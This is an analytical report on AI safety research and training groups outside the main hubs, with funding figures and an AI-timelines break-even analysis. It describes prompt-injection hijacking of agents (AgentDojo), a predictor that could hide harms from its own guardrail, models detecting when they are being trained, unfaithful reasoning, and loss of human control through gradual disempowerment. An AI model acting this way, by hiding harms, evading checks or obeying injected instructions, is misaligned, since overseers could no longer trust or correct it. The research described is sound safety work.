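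The treatment of southern Africa is a warning for anyone designing an AI incident reporting system. If a government is the first to report an intrusion, other countries may cut their connections to its networks, and a company that reports first may lose customers to a rival that kept quiet. An international scheme would need to protect countries much as Australia plans to protect companies that report on time, for example with a promise not to impose restrictions on a country only because it reported first.

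## What safety groups outside the hubs have achieved

The laboratories that found Omicron had trained staff and steady work long before the pandemic, whereas most AI safety non-profits outside the Bay Area, London and Washington are less than ten years old. Some do research, but many more mainly teach newcomers.

Judging these groups fairly requires knowing, for each result, where its authors worked, who funded and supervised the work, whose computers they used, and whether a developer, a government or other researchers used the result. A student in Buenos Aires may depend on a mentor in London, and a team in San Francisco may build on an idea from Prague, so an author's location alone shows little about which places contributed. It also matters whether the hubs would have produced the same result anyway, and similar work from elsewhere offers some evidence of that.

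### Prague and the gradual loss of human influence

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) is a small team at Charles University in Prague. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work, so they run into trouble if they neglect the people who do it. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

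If AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply, the need for people disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the profits to influence politics and public opinion. In the milder version, people stay rich but have little say over what the economy produces, while in the severe one they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

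Prague deserves much of the credit because Jan Kulveit, one of the two lead authors, works there. Two of the other five authors were in Montreal and Toronto. The group still had ties to the hubs. One co-author also worked for a British government research agency in London, and Kulveit is a former research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit* page. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Estonian entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn's money, was an early funder of the group. The work needed no compute or access to unreleased models.

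The general idea predated the Prague paper. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI in San Francisco, had described a slow loss of human control in 2019, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then in Edinburgh, published an account of accumulating AI harms in early 2024. The Prague paper mainly added the argument that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour, and worked it out for the economy, culture and the state together. Someone else would probably have made this argument eventually, though not necessarily in Berkeley.

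Other researchers soon used the paper. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turned its economic scenario into a flowchart in which AI displaces workers until people cannot pay for basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the original paper and Kasirzadeh's version for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is reasonable, since a society with failing institutions may struggle to keep building data centres.

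The most notable use was at a frontier developer, Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or script personal decisions. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more highly than usual. The problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team could not determine why.

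Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also written the Prague paper, so the study partly continued their own work. They could hardly have done it without Anthropic, because only Anthropic had the conversations. The study measures effects on individual users, and its link to the wider scenario is an argument that teams of people and AI, with distorted values, could outcompete people working alone. It is not publicly known whether the findings changed how Anthropic trains Claude.

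### LawZero's predictor

LawZero is a non-profit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, the AI research institute he founded, and had about 40 staff by July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). It is trying to build Scientist AI, a kind of AI that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect Scientist AI to be safer than today's chatbots. Chatbots learn by imitating human writing and then by earning approval for their answers. Imitation could teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and seeking approval could teach them to influence people. To avoid both, Scientist AI would train on data that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it would treat a person's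 wishes as something to explain, not copy. Its training would also never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer.

A safety check, or guardrail, would decide whether to release each answer. Let *p* be the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system answers, and *p*₀ the probability if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer when

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) > *α*

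where *α* is a limit set in advance. If answering would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a limit of 2 would block the answer and a limit of 3 would let it through.

The guardrail relies on the same predictor, so a predictor that hid harms could defeat it. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor. The bound depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated false answers. Suppose a disaster needs ten particular underestimates of risk, and each arises by accident in one predictor out of ten. If the errors are independent, only one predictor in ten billion has all ten. If a single flaw in training can cause all ten at once, the figure could be close to one in ten. To address this, the theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare initially and that training does not favour them. Most of the dispute about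 the design will therefore be about whether real training meets those conditions.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They list what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but have not yet written a complete method for it. LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it has proposed experiments to test them (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

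Montreal's share of this work is larger than Prague's share of its own paper. Ten of the 16 authors work at LawZero, four are at the consultancy Arb Research, and only one lists an employer in a hub, the University of California, Berkeley. LawZero's early funding came largely from the United States. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, put the total at more than US$35 million by August 2025, and Patriquin also names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as a backer. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, according to LawZero.

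In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, roughly six times what it had raised by August 2025. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and use a dedicated computing cluster in Canada, built with two Canadian companies. It will depend much less on American donors, but more on two governments that want a national AI industry as well as safer AI. Canada's AI minister praised it for strengthening "sovereign AI capacity". That goal fits awkwardly with LawZero's non-profit status, which BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says it chose to insulate itself from market and government pressure.

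LawZero has been more successful at persuading governments to fund its idea than at showing that the idea works. When Patriquin visited in July, its managers had not decided what they would eventually sell, though they planned to offer a guardrail for other companies' models in the near term. No frontier developer appears to have adopted one from LawZero. Researchers have started to build on the design. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI's predictor as one component in a larger system of independent checks and operational controls, but does not test it.

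The team has also produced smaller results that do not depend on its main idea. In an experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page, the researchers disturbed the internal signals of open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then asked the models which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance is common in training, so models might be able to notice when developers are training them. Anyone with moderate compute can repeat this test, in Montreal or elsewhere.

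LawZero is a poor template for other cities because Bengio is the most-cited computer scientist in the world and had worked in Montreal for three decades. A funder can't create those circumstances with a grant, but it can look for other senior researchers who are unlikely to move.

### A Zurich benchmark and a Singapore agenda

University groups that never describe themselves as part of the AI safety field may have the best record of practical use. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich and a local start-up published AgentDojo, which tests whether someone can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails or web pages it reads. It has 97 everyday tasks and 629 security tests. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute improved the tool and used it to test an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the institute's new attack worked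 81% of the time.

The researchers were in Zurich and needed only ordinary access to commercial models. Florian Tramèr, who heads the university group, took his doctorate at Stanford, so he trained partly in a hub. His career shows that researchers also leave the hubs when a strong university offers a permanent job, although people usually discuss movement in the other direction.

Asia's best-known contribution was the Singapore Consensus, an agreement on research priorities. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff of American AI developers and scientists from Chinese universities. It sorted research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. Singapore's government hosted the meeting, so this was only partly the work of non-government groups. Researchers in the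 hubs were already studying nearly all of the listed problems, and there is no clear sign that the agreement changed any funder's or developer's plans. Singapore's main contribution was providing a place where American and Chinese scientists were both willing to meet.

### Training programmes in Latin America and Africa

The other groups mostly train people for the field. Their figures usually come from organisers who are asking for money, which is a reason for caution even if every number is accurate.

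The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is among the better documented groups. It counts more than 120 members in its messaging groups and at least three published papers. It offers a 13-week course, weekly technical practice, and a six-month research programme with a mentor and a stipend. In Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, its organisers report helping five members (about 4%), including the hub's own directors, into full-time safety jobs and 20 into outside fellowships and courses. The fellowships and courses listed add up to 25 placements, so some people probably took more than one.

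A related programme at the University of Buenos Aires received $77,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for six months of scholarships, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025). One of its two leaders, Iván Arcuschin, was also the lead author of a well-known 2025 paper on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It found that, when asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind in London were among his co-authors and supervised the work, so credit for the result belongs to both cities. Arcuschin then helped run a programme where students in Buenos Aires could find mentors at their own university.

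Condor Camp runs short residential courses for Brazilian students. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records a grant of $652,465. After three camps, organisers said in Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp* that 4% of participants held AI safety positions, such as research at GovAI, a British policy institute. The page does not give the number of participants. If the grant had paid for 100 students, 4% would be four people, or about $163,000 each. Some students may enter the field years later, so the cost per person could be much lower.

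The organisers then took the idea to South Africa with a seven-day camp for 25 people. According to their report on Manifund, six participants went on to build local groups, including the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Another two worked on evaluations for UK AISI through a Cape Town organisation. Surveys before and after the camp found that the number of participants who worried about not knowing enough fell from 15 to 8. A drop in worry right after a camp is weak evidence about careers, but two people working on evaluations for a government institute is a concrete result.

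AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, also ran a research fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI agents can work together without harming each other or the people they serve. Each place costs about $20,500, including the stipend, accommodation and research managers, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The programme had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. The organisers hoped to reach researchers who struggle to get visas because of their nationality. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes the fellows' work, including a test of whether agents know when to share private information and a tool for checking whether agents represent people's views faithfully. It is too early to tell whether anyone else will use the test or the tool.

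Kenya's ILINA Program works on law and policy. In its 2025 call for fellows, it sought research on how existing law could prevent catastrophic risks, how to stop AI from helping with biological attacks, and how governments in the global south could influence AI development. Iluobe and Selvan found that African official documents mostly leave out these subjects. According to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the programme wanted to pay fellows $12,000 each but was still $79,950 short of its goal, or about six stipends. ILINA says it has a good record of getting Africans into leading fellowships and organisations but gives no numbers.

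Much of ILINA's support comes from outside Kenya. A Berkeley charity receives grants on its behalf, and its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI. Abungu and 24 co-authors wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues), a plan for African governments that proposes a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. If the African Union sets one up, ILINA will have had some influence on policy, though it would be hard to separate from that of the other co-authors.

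Weekend events are cheaper and easier to organise, but their effects are harder to trace. According to *Running Two AI Safety Hackathon Hubs in Mexico*, four projects from two linked hackathons ranked in the top half of a contest across the global south and one in the top fifth. One of them, on protecting a middle power's sovereignty, continued into a fellowship. The organiser of a similar event in Colombia writes in *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* that the impact of such a weekend comes mostly from what happens afterwards. The main follow-up was still pending when the post appeared.

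### What a new researcher costs

The most useful estimate concerns AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work part-time on research projects. It has run online, so participants can live anywhere. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin used surveys and tracked what participants did later. They estimated that 5% to 10% became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, according to The Nonlinear Library's summary. The camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. These ranges are consistent with spending about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

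The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and the directors of the firm that wrote it had attended the camp. The report discloses this conflict of interest, and Holton investigated independently. A larger uncertainty is that the estimate depends on guessing what people would have done without the camp, and grateful alumni may exaggerate its effect. Still, estimating the difference the camp made is the right aim, and most of the other programmes do not attempt it.

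| Programme | People reached | Reported result | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Online teams from any country | 5–10% became researchers who otherwise would not have | $12,000–30,000 per added researcher |
| Buenos Aires hub | More than 120 members | 5 in full-time safety jobs, 20 in outside programmes | $77,000 for a separate university scheme |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Three camps | 4% in safety positions | $652,465 grant for 2024 |
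| Condor Camp, South Africa | 25 | 6 building local groups, 2 working on UK AISI evaluations | No figure found |
| Cape Town fellowship | 6 funded places | Research projects | $20,500 per fellow |
| ILINA, Kenya | No figure found | Placements, without numbers | $12,000 stipend per fellow |

If a programme costs *c* per participant and a share *s* of them join the field only because of it, each added researcher costs *c*/*s*. At $20,500 per fellow, the Cape Town fellowship would need 68% of its fellows to join only because of it to match the upper end of the AI Safety Camp range, which no programme is likely to achieve. The comparison is unfair to Cape Town, because its fellows were paid to do research during the programme, while the camp reached many people at an earlier stage. It is better to judge expensive fellowships by the research they produce and cheap courses by how many people they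 bring into the field.

For introductory teaching, local groups can be as cheap as central ones, and they can reach people whose written applications are weak. Organisers of local groups say that people often ask why they don't send newcomers to an online course based in Britain or America, such as BlueDot Impact's. In early 2025 BlueDot accepted only 28% of applicants to its technical course and 47% to its governance course, and it sometimes turned away people who later did well. A volunteer network that helps local groups run similar courses had served about 400 participants for little more than the price of a video-call subscription.

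### Whether these groups feed the hubs

One reading of this record is that groups outside the hubs mostly supply the hubs with people. Much of their money comes from American donors, their organisers often trained in Britain or the United States, and the successes they report are often placements elsewhere. Some organisations also leave, as BlueDot did when it moved its headquarters to San Francisco after growing out of a student community in Cambridge, England. Nobody publishes the share of trainees who moved to a hub, so the strength of this pattern is unknown.

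The placements from Buenos Aires were more mixed. Of the 25 on the organisers' list, 16 were in three programmes: ML4Good, which began in France and runs short camps in several countries; MARS, in Cambridge; and SPAR, which is remote. Some of the others were in London, but most of the training did not require anyone to leave Argentina permanently. Two of the three employers the organisers name, Equistamp and Apart Research, hire remote workers.

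Some of these groups have also created organisations that stayed outside the hubs. ML4Good and the French Center for AI Safety both came from a student group at the École Normale Supérieure. A co-founder of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, has said that a shared office in Amsterdam played a major role in bringing the founders together. These are only a few cases, but in each, what people value most about Berkeley happened in a European city with a handful of safety researchers.

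A person can also join the field by moving to a hub. If a student in Recife who would have become a banker attends a camp and ends up studying AI policy in London, the field has gained a researcher and Brazil has lost a possible adviser. This is a good result for someone who cares mainly about research, but not for someone who wants Brazil's government to be able to judge a developer's claims, unless she returns or keeps advising people at home. Funders should decide which of these goals they are paying for, because a programme can achieve one without the other.

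There is some evidence that these programmes find people the hubs would have missed, though it is weaker than their organisers suggest. The AI Safety Camp estimate points to a real effect, and many participants are students in places where the hubs rarely recruit. But some of the most ambitious students would have found the field on their own. The case for these programmes is strongest for people who cannot easily move, because their alternative is often another career.

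### The groups nobody hears about

Every group described so far survived long enough to publish something. Suppose donors start 20 local groups of 50 people each. Fifteen close without placing anyone in a safety job, and the other five each report that 4% of their members found one. A reader who sees only those five will conclude that 4% is normal, but the rate across all 20 groups is 10 people out of 1,000, or 1%.

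Very few groups announce that they have failed. The clearest closure was that of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Kulveit had worked. It employed many of the first people to study AI risk seriously, but its host, the university's philosophy faculty, stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024. Oxford is only an hour from London, so the institute was hardly isolated, and it did not close for lack of money or talent. A group inside a university depends on administrators who may not care about its mission, and ACS could face the same problem at Charles University.

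Gaps in reported results are more common than closures. University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists more than six publications, over 20 researchers trained, and influence on policy in at least two African countries, but doesn't make clear whether these are achievements or targets. The organisers' *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) reports that projects from the 2025 edition led to papers, funded follow-up work and full-time jobs, but doesn't give the number of jobs. None of the Latin American or African programmes compares its participants with applicants it turned away, which would be the simplest way to estimate its effect.

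Research groups and training programmes also succeed for different reasons. Prague, Montreal and Zurich each had senior researchers with secure university posts before they produced anything that others used. The groups in Buenos Aires, Nairobi and Cape Town are trying to train students to that level, which will take much longer than the one or two years their grants usually cover. Funders could learn a lot cheaply by asking every programme to report, one year and three years later, where each participant lives, what job they have, and what happened to the runners-up.

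## How AI timelines change the value of building capacity elsewhere

The groups training students in Buenos Aires, Nairobi and Cape Town will need years to produce senior researchers, and a funder has to judge whether there is time. That depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level of capability. Someone who joins an established team in London or Berkeley can be useful within months. A new team elsewhere must first find money, a director and staff, but it may later do work that established teams abroad cannot, such as advising its own government. If the most dangerous period begins in two years, most of that work will come too late.

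### How long institutions take to build

Three public projects give a rough idea of the delay between an announcement and the first output that outsiders could use.

| Project | Announced | First useful output | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI institute | April 2023 | Test results for five models, May 2024 | 13 months |
| Canada's AI institute | April 2024 | Grading for a joint exercise, mid-2025 | About 14 months |
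| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | Legal duties on developers, August 2025 | 51 months |

Britain is close to the best case for building capacity elsewhere. Its AI safety institute began as a taskforce with £100 million and the prime minister's personal support, and it was based in London, where Google DeepMind had trained many of the people the institute needed.

Canada's first contribution came almost as quickly but was much smaller. More than two years after the announcement, the country was still advertising for staff to evaluate frontier models. The time to a first output therefore understates how long a government needs to build a full testing team.

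Laws take longer. The EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, 63 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The original proposal had no rules specifically for these models, and legislators added them during negotiations. Even counting from the political agreement in December 2023, the wait was almost 32 months.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a funder can pay for a researcher in a hub, who starts after half a year and then produces one unit of useful work a year. The same money could instead build a team elsewhere, which starts after three years and then produces two units a year. Let *T* be the number of years until this work stops being useful, for example because AI systems do it better or the catastrophe it was meant to prevent has happened. By then the researcher has produced *T* − 0.5 units and the team 2(*T* − 3), or nothing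 if *T* is below three. The two amounts are equal when *T* is 5.5.

The funder doesn't know *T*. Suppose she gives a 40% chance to two years, 30% to five and 30% to fifteen.

| Years until the work stops being useful | Chance | Hub | Local, 2 units a year | Local, 1 unit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 30% | 14.5 | 24 | 12 |
| Average | | 6.3 | 8.4 | 4.2 |

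The hub option does better in 70% of cases, but the local option with two units a year does better on average, because it trails by at most 1.5 units when timelines are short and leads by 9.5 when they are long. A funder will therefore choose the local team if they weigh outcomes by their probability, but the hub if they consider only the most likely outcome.

If the local team produces only one unit a year, it never catches up with the hub, however long timelines are. Given these probabilities, the local team must produce at least 1.5 units a year to match the hub on average. The funder therefore needs to know both how productive the local team would be and how much time is left.

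Ordinary research is unlikely to reach that figure per person, since the patent studies suggest that researchers in much smaller clusters produce somewhat less than those in hubs. A local team could reach it if the same money paid for two researchers instead of one, or if the team did something no hub team could, such as helping a regulator use its powers.

The delay before a local team can start matters almost as much. A team that started after one year, roughly the time Britain and Canada took to produce a first result, would need about 1.1 units a year to match the hub, while one that took five years, as the EU's law did, would need 2.1.

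The result also depends on how much probability the funder puts on long timelines. If she puts 60% on two years, 30% on five and 10% on fifteen, the hub averages 3.7 units and the local team 3.6, which is almost the same.

Some people who expect short timelines would object that a unit of work is worth more if time is short, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. This is reasonable, but with the original chances, the hub option does better on average only if a unit of work in the two-year case is worth more than 4.5 times as much as a unit in the others.

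### What forecasters expect

The 5.5-year break-even point, counted from late 2026, falls in spring 2032. Some published forecasts fall before that date and others after it, partly because they concern different events.

The shortest of these timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human team with no AI.

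OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the company's target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can advance both AI and alignment research under human supervision. When OpenAI's chief executive first announced the goal, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described it as AI that can handle entire research projects. A company's target is weaker evidence of what it will achieve than a forecast is.

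Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has questions on two kinds of general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers the easier kind, a single system that can pass several tests, including a conversation test and a university-entrance mathematics exam. The harder kind must also have physical skills, such as assembling a model car.

The longest timelines are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

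| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 (median) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 (median) |
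| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 (median) |

The survey's dates are conditional on the event happening before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that condition, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

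The AI Futures forecast depends heavily on a few estimates that are hard to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version of the method, which predicts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method takes the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required speed-up of 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

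METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought its study was biased towards low figures. With a starting value of 1.2 and the other estimates unchanged, the same calculation gives May 2029. Part of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR's newer estimates then changed the group's forecasts. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of how AI might automate its own development. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though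 they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

Others who follow the same evidence are less sure. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's real work grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests implied.

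The experts with the longest timelines have underestimated the pace of progress on at least one near-term measure. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. The Metaculus forecasts have other weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus users seem to be unusually interested in AI, and that a system could pass the general AI tests without being able to do most remote jobs.

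Forecasts also change faster than anyone can build an institute, so a funder who reversed her plans after each update would never finish one. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 2027. By July 2026, it had moved ten months later.

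None of these events exactly matches *T* in the calculation. If AI systems can do most safety research in 2028, a research team abroad may become less useful that year. But a government's incident response team would probably have more work than before, so it would stay valuable well after 2028.

### Why short timelines might favour spreading

Governments everywhere may have to deal with dangerous AI systems soon, whatever the hubs do. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models match American ones from about six and a half months earlier. If this continues, by mid-2027 criminals will be able to download Chinese models that can hack as well as the American models of late 2026. Waiting for a better forecast would not protect hospitals in cities such as Lima from attacks using these models.

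Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. To share warnings and attack records, each country needs people who can understand them, but it does not need a frontier lab.

Short timelines also leave little time to negotiate. The next AI summit takes place in Geneva in June 2027. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for that meeting. Under it, middle powers would give access to their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits, and would pool testing facilities and incident reports. There isn't time to build an institute before June, but a government could borrow two experts and train a few officials.

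In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers are damaging their own positions because they don't understand how fast AI is advancing. If he is right, informing officials is among the most urgent work outside the hubs. Some governments are already making choices that may be hard to reverse. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes pressure to choose between an American supply-chain group and a Chinese-led cooperation organisation. Kazakhstan has joined both, but the US State Department says that trusted partners cannot be "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives. These groups are mainly about trade and influence, but membership could later affect which models a country can get and whose safety standards it uses.

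Informed governments might also lengthen the timelines. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody slows development substantially, and Zvi notes that an agreement between labs or governments would push the dates back. However, a slowdown would depend mostly on the United States and China, so a funder whose main aim is a slowdown should probably pay for work in Washington and Beijing before work in Lima.

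### Why automated research might make the hubs decisive

If AI systems start to do most safety research, an extra human researcher may matter less than access to the best models and enough chips to run them. OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. OpenAI already treats compute as one limit on progress, and expects it may matter more as other limits disappear.

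In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about seven times the cost of a place on the Cape Town fellowship. A fellow without such a budget might soon work much more slowly than a similar researcher at OpenAI.

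If automation doubles the output of the hub researcher in the example but does nothing for the local team, both produce two units a year, and the local team never catches up because the hub started earlier. But if automation doubles both outputs from the end of year three, the local team catches up after 4.25 years instead of 5.5. The hub has produced 2.5 units by the end of year three, and the local team, now producing four units a year against the hub's two, makes up the difference in 15 months. Automation therefore favours the hubs only to the extent that people elsewhere can't use it.

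A safety team in Cape Town can pay to use a released model, but not one that a developer uses only internally. The American order of June 2026 showed that even released models can become unavailable overnight. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier labs hold most of the insight into models' strengths and weaknesses. A safety team inside a lab might get to use automated researchers months before anyone outside does, and those months could matter more than years of earlier work.

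Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, expects advanced AI to leave middle powers far behind by default. It advises them to help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI. It admits that securing this access is the hard part, since Britain, for example, could do little if Washington refused.

The case for the hubs is weaker for work that depends on authority or trust. An automated researcher could write a test of a model's answers in Hausa, but a ministry would still need someone to decide whether to act on the result. Full automation is also still a forecast. OpenAI reports that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set its research priorities.

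### Capacity that is useful in different futures

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and how large the gap is between the best AI and cheap alternatives. They call these Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that others can't copy, because chips are scarce and the companies have stopped competitors from training models on their outputs.

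The speed of AI progress and the size of the leader's advantage are connected, since large amounts of compute can increase both, and the world may move from one scenario to another. At present the gap is modest. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), identifies the speed at which open models catch up as the main factor keeping advanced AI within reach of smaller states. But a six-month gap matters more when progress is faster. If AI advances at twice its old rate, a country six months behind is missing what used to be a year of progress.

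Applying the same two variables to AI safety capacity outside the hubs gives these ratings, which are a rough judgement and not Carnegie's own.

| Capacity | Fast progress, large gap | Fast progress, small gap | Slow progress, large gap | Slow progress, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring networks and responding to incidents | High | Very high | High | High |
| Officials who can judge technical claims | High | High | High | High |
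| Testing open-weight models | Low | High | Low | High |
| Agreed access to unreleased models | High, but easily lost | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Training students from the beginning | Low | Low | High | High |

Monitoring and well-informed officials are useful in every case, and a government can have the first people in place within a year. Testing open-weight models loses much of its value as the gap widens, so a country that relied on it alone would be poorly prepared for Chokepoint World.

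Access agreements matter most when the gap is large, which is also when the US government has the most reason to withdraw access. ECFR recommends that middle powers make guaranteed access their first priority. A strong position in the supply chain takes a long time to build, so if AI progress is fast, it mostly helps countries that already have one.

Training students is useful mainly if AI progress is slow. In the example, a programme that produces its first capable researcher after five years is worthless in 70% of cases. Training could still be a good investment for a funder who thinks the survey experts' dates have a substantial chance of being right, and student groups cost far less than institutes.

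When the right choice isn't clear, Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and protect themselves against the most dangerous futures. Zvi also rejects any plan that would fail if the crucial events came in 2027, or if they came later. A government or donor could begin with a team of three or four people who monitor networks, brief ministers and test downloaded models. It could then decide in 2028 whether to expand the team into an institute, when the team will have handled real incidents and OpenAI will have met or missed its target.
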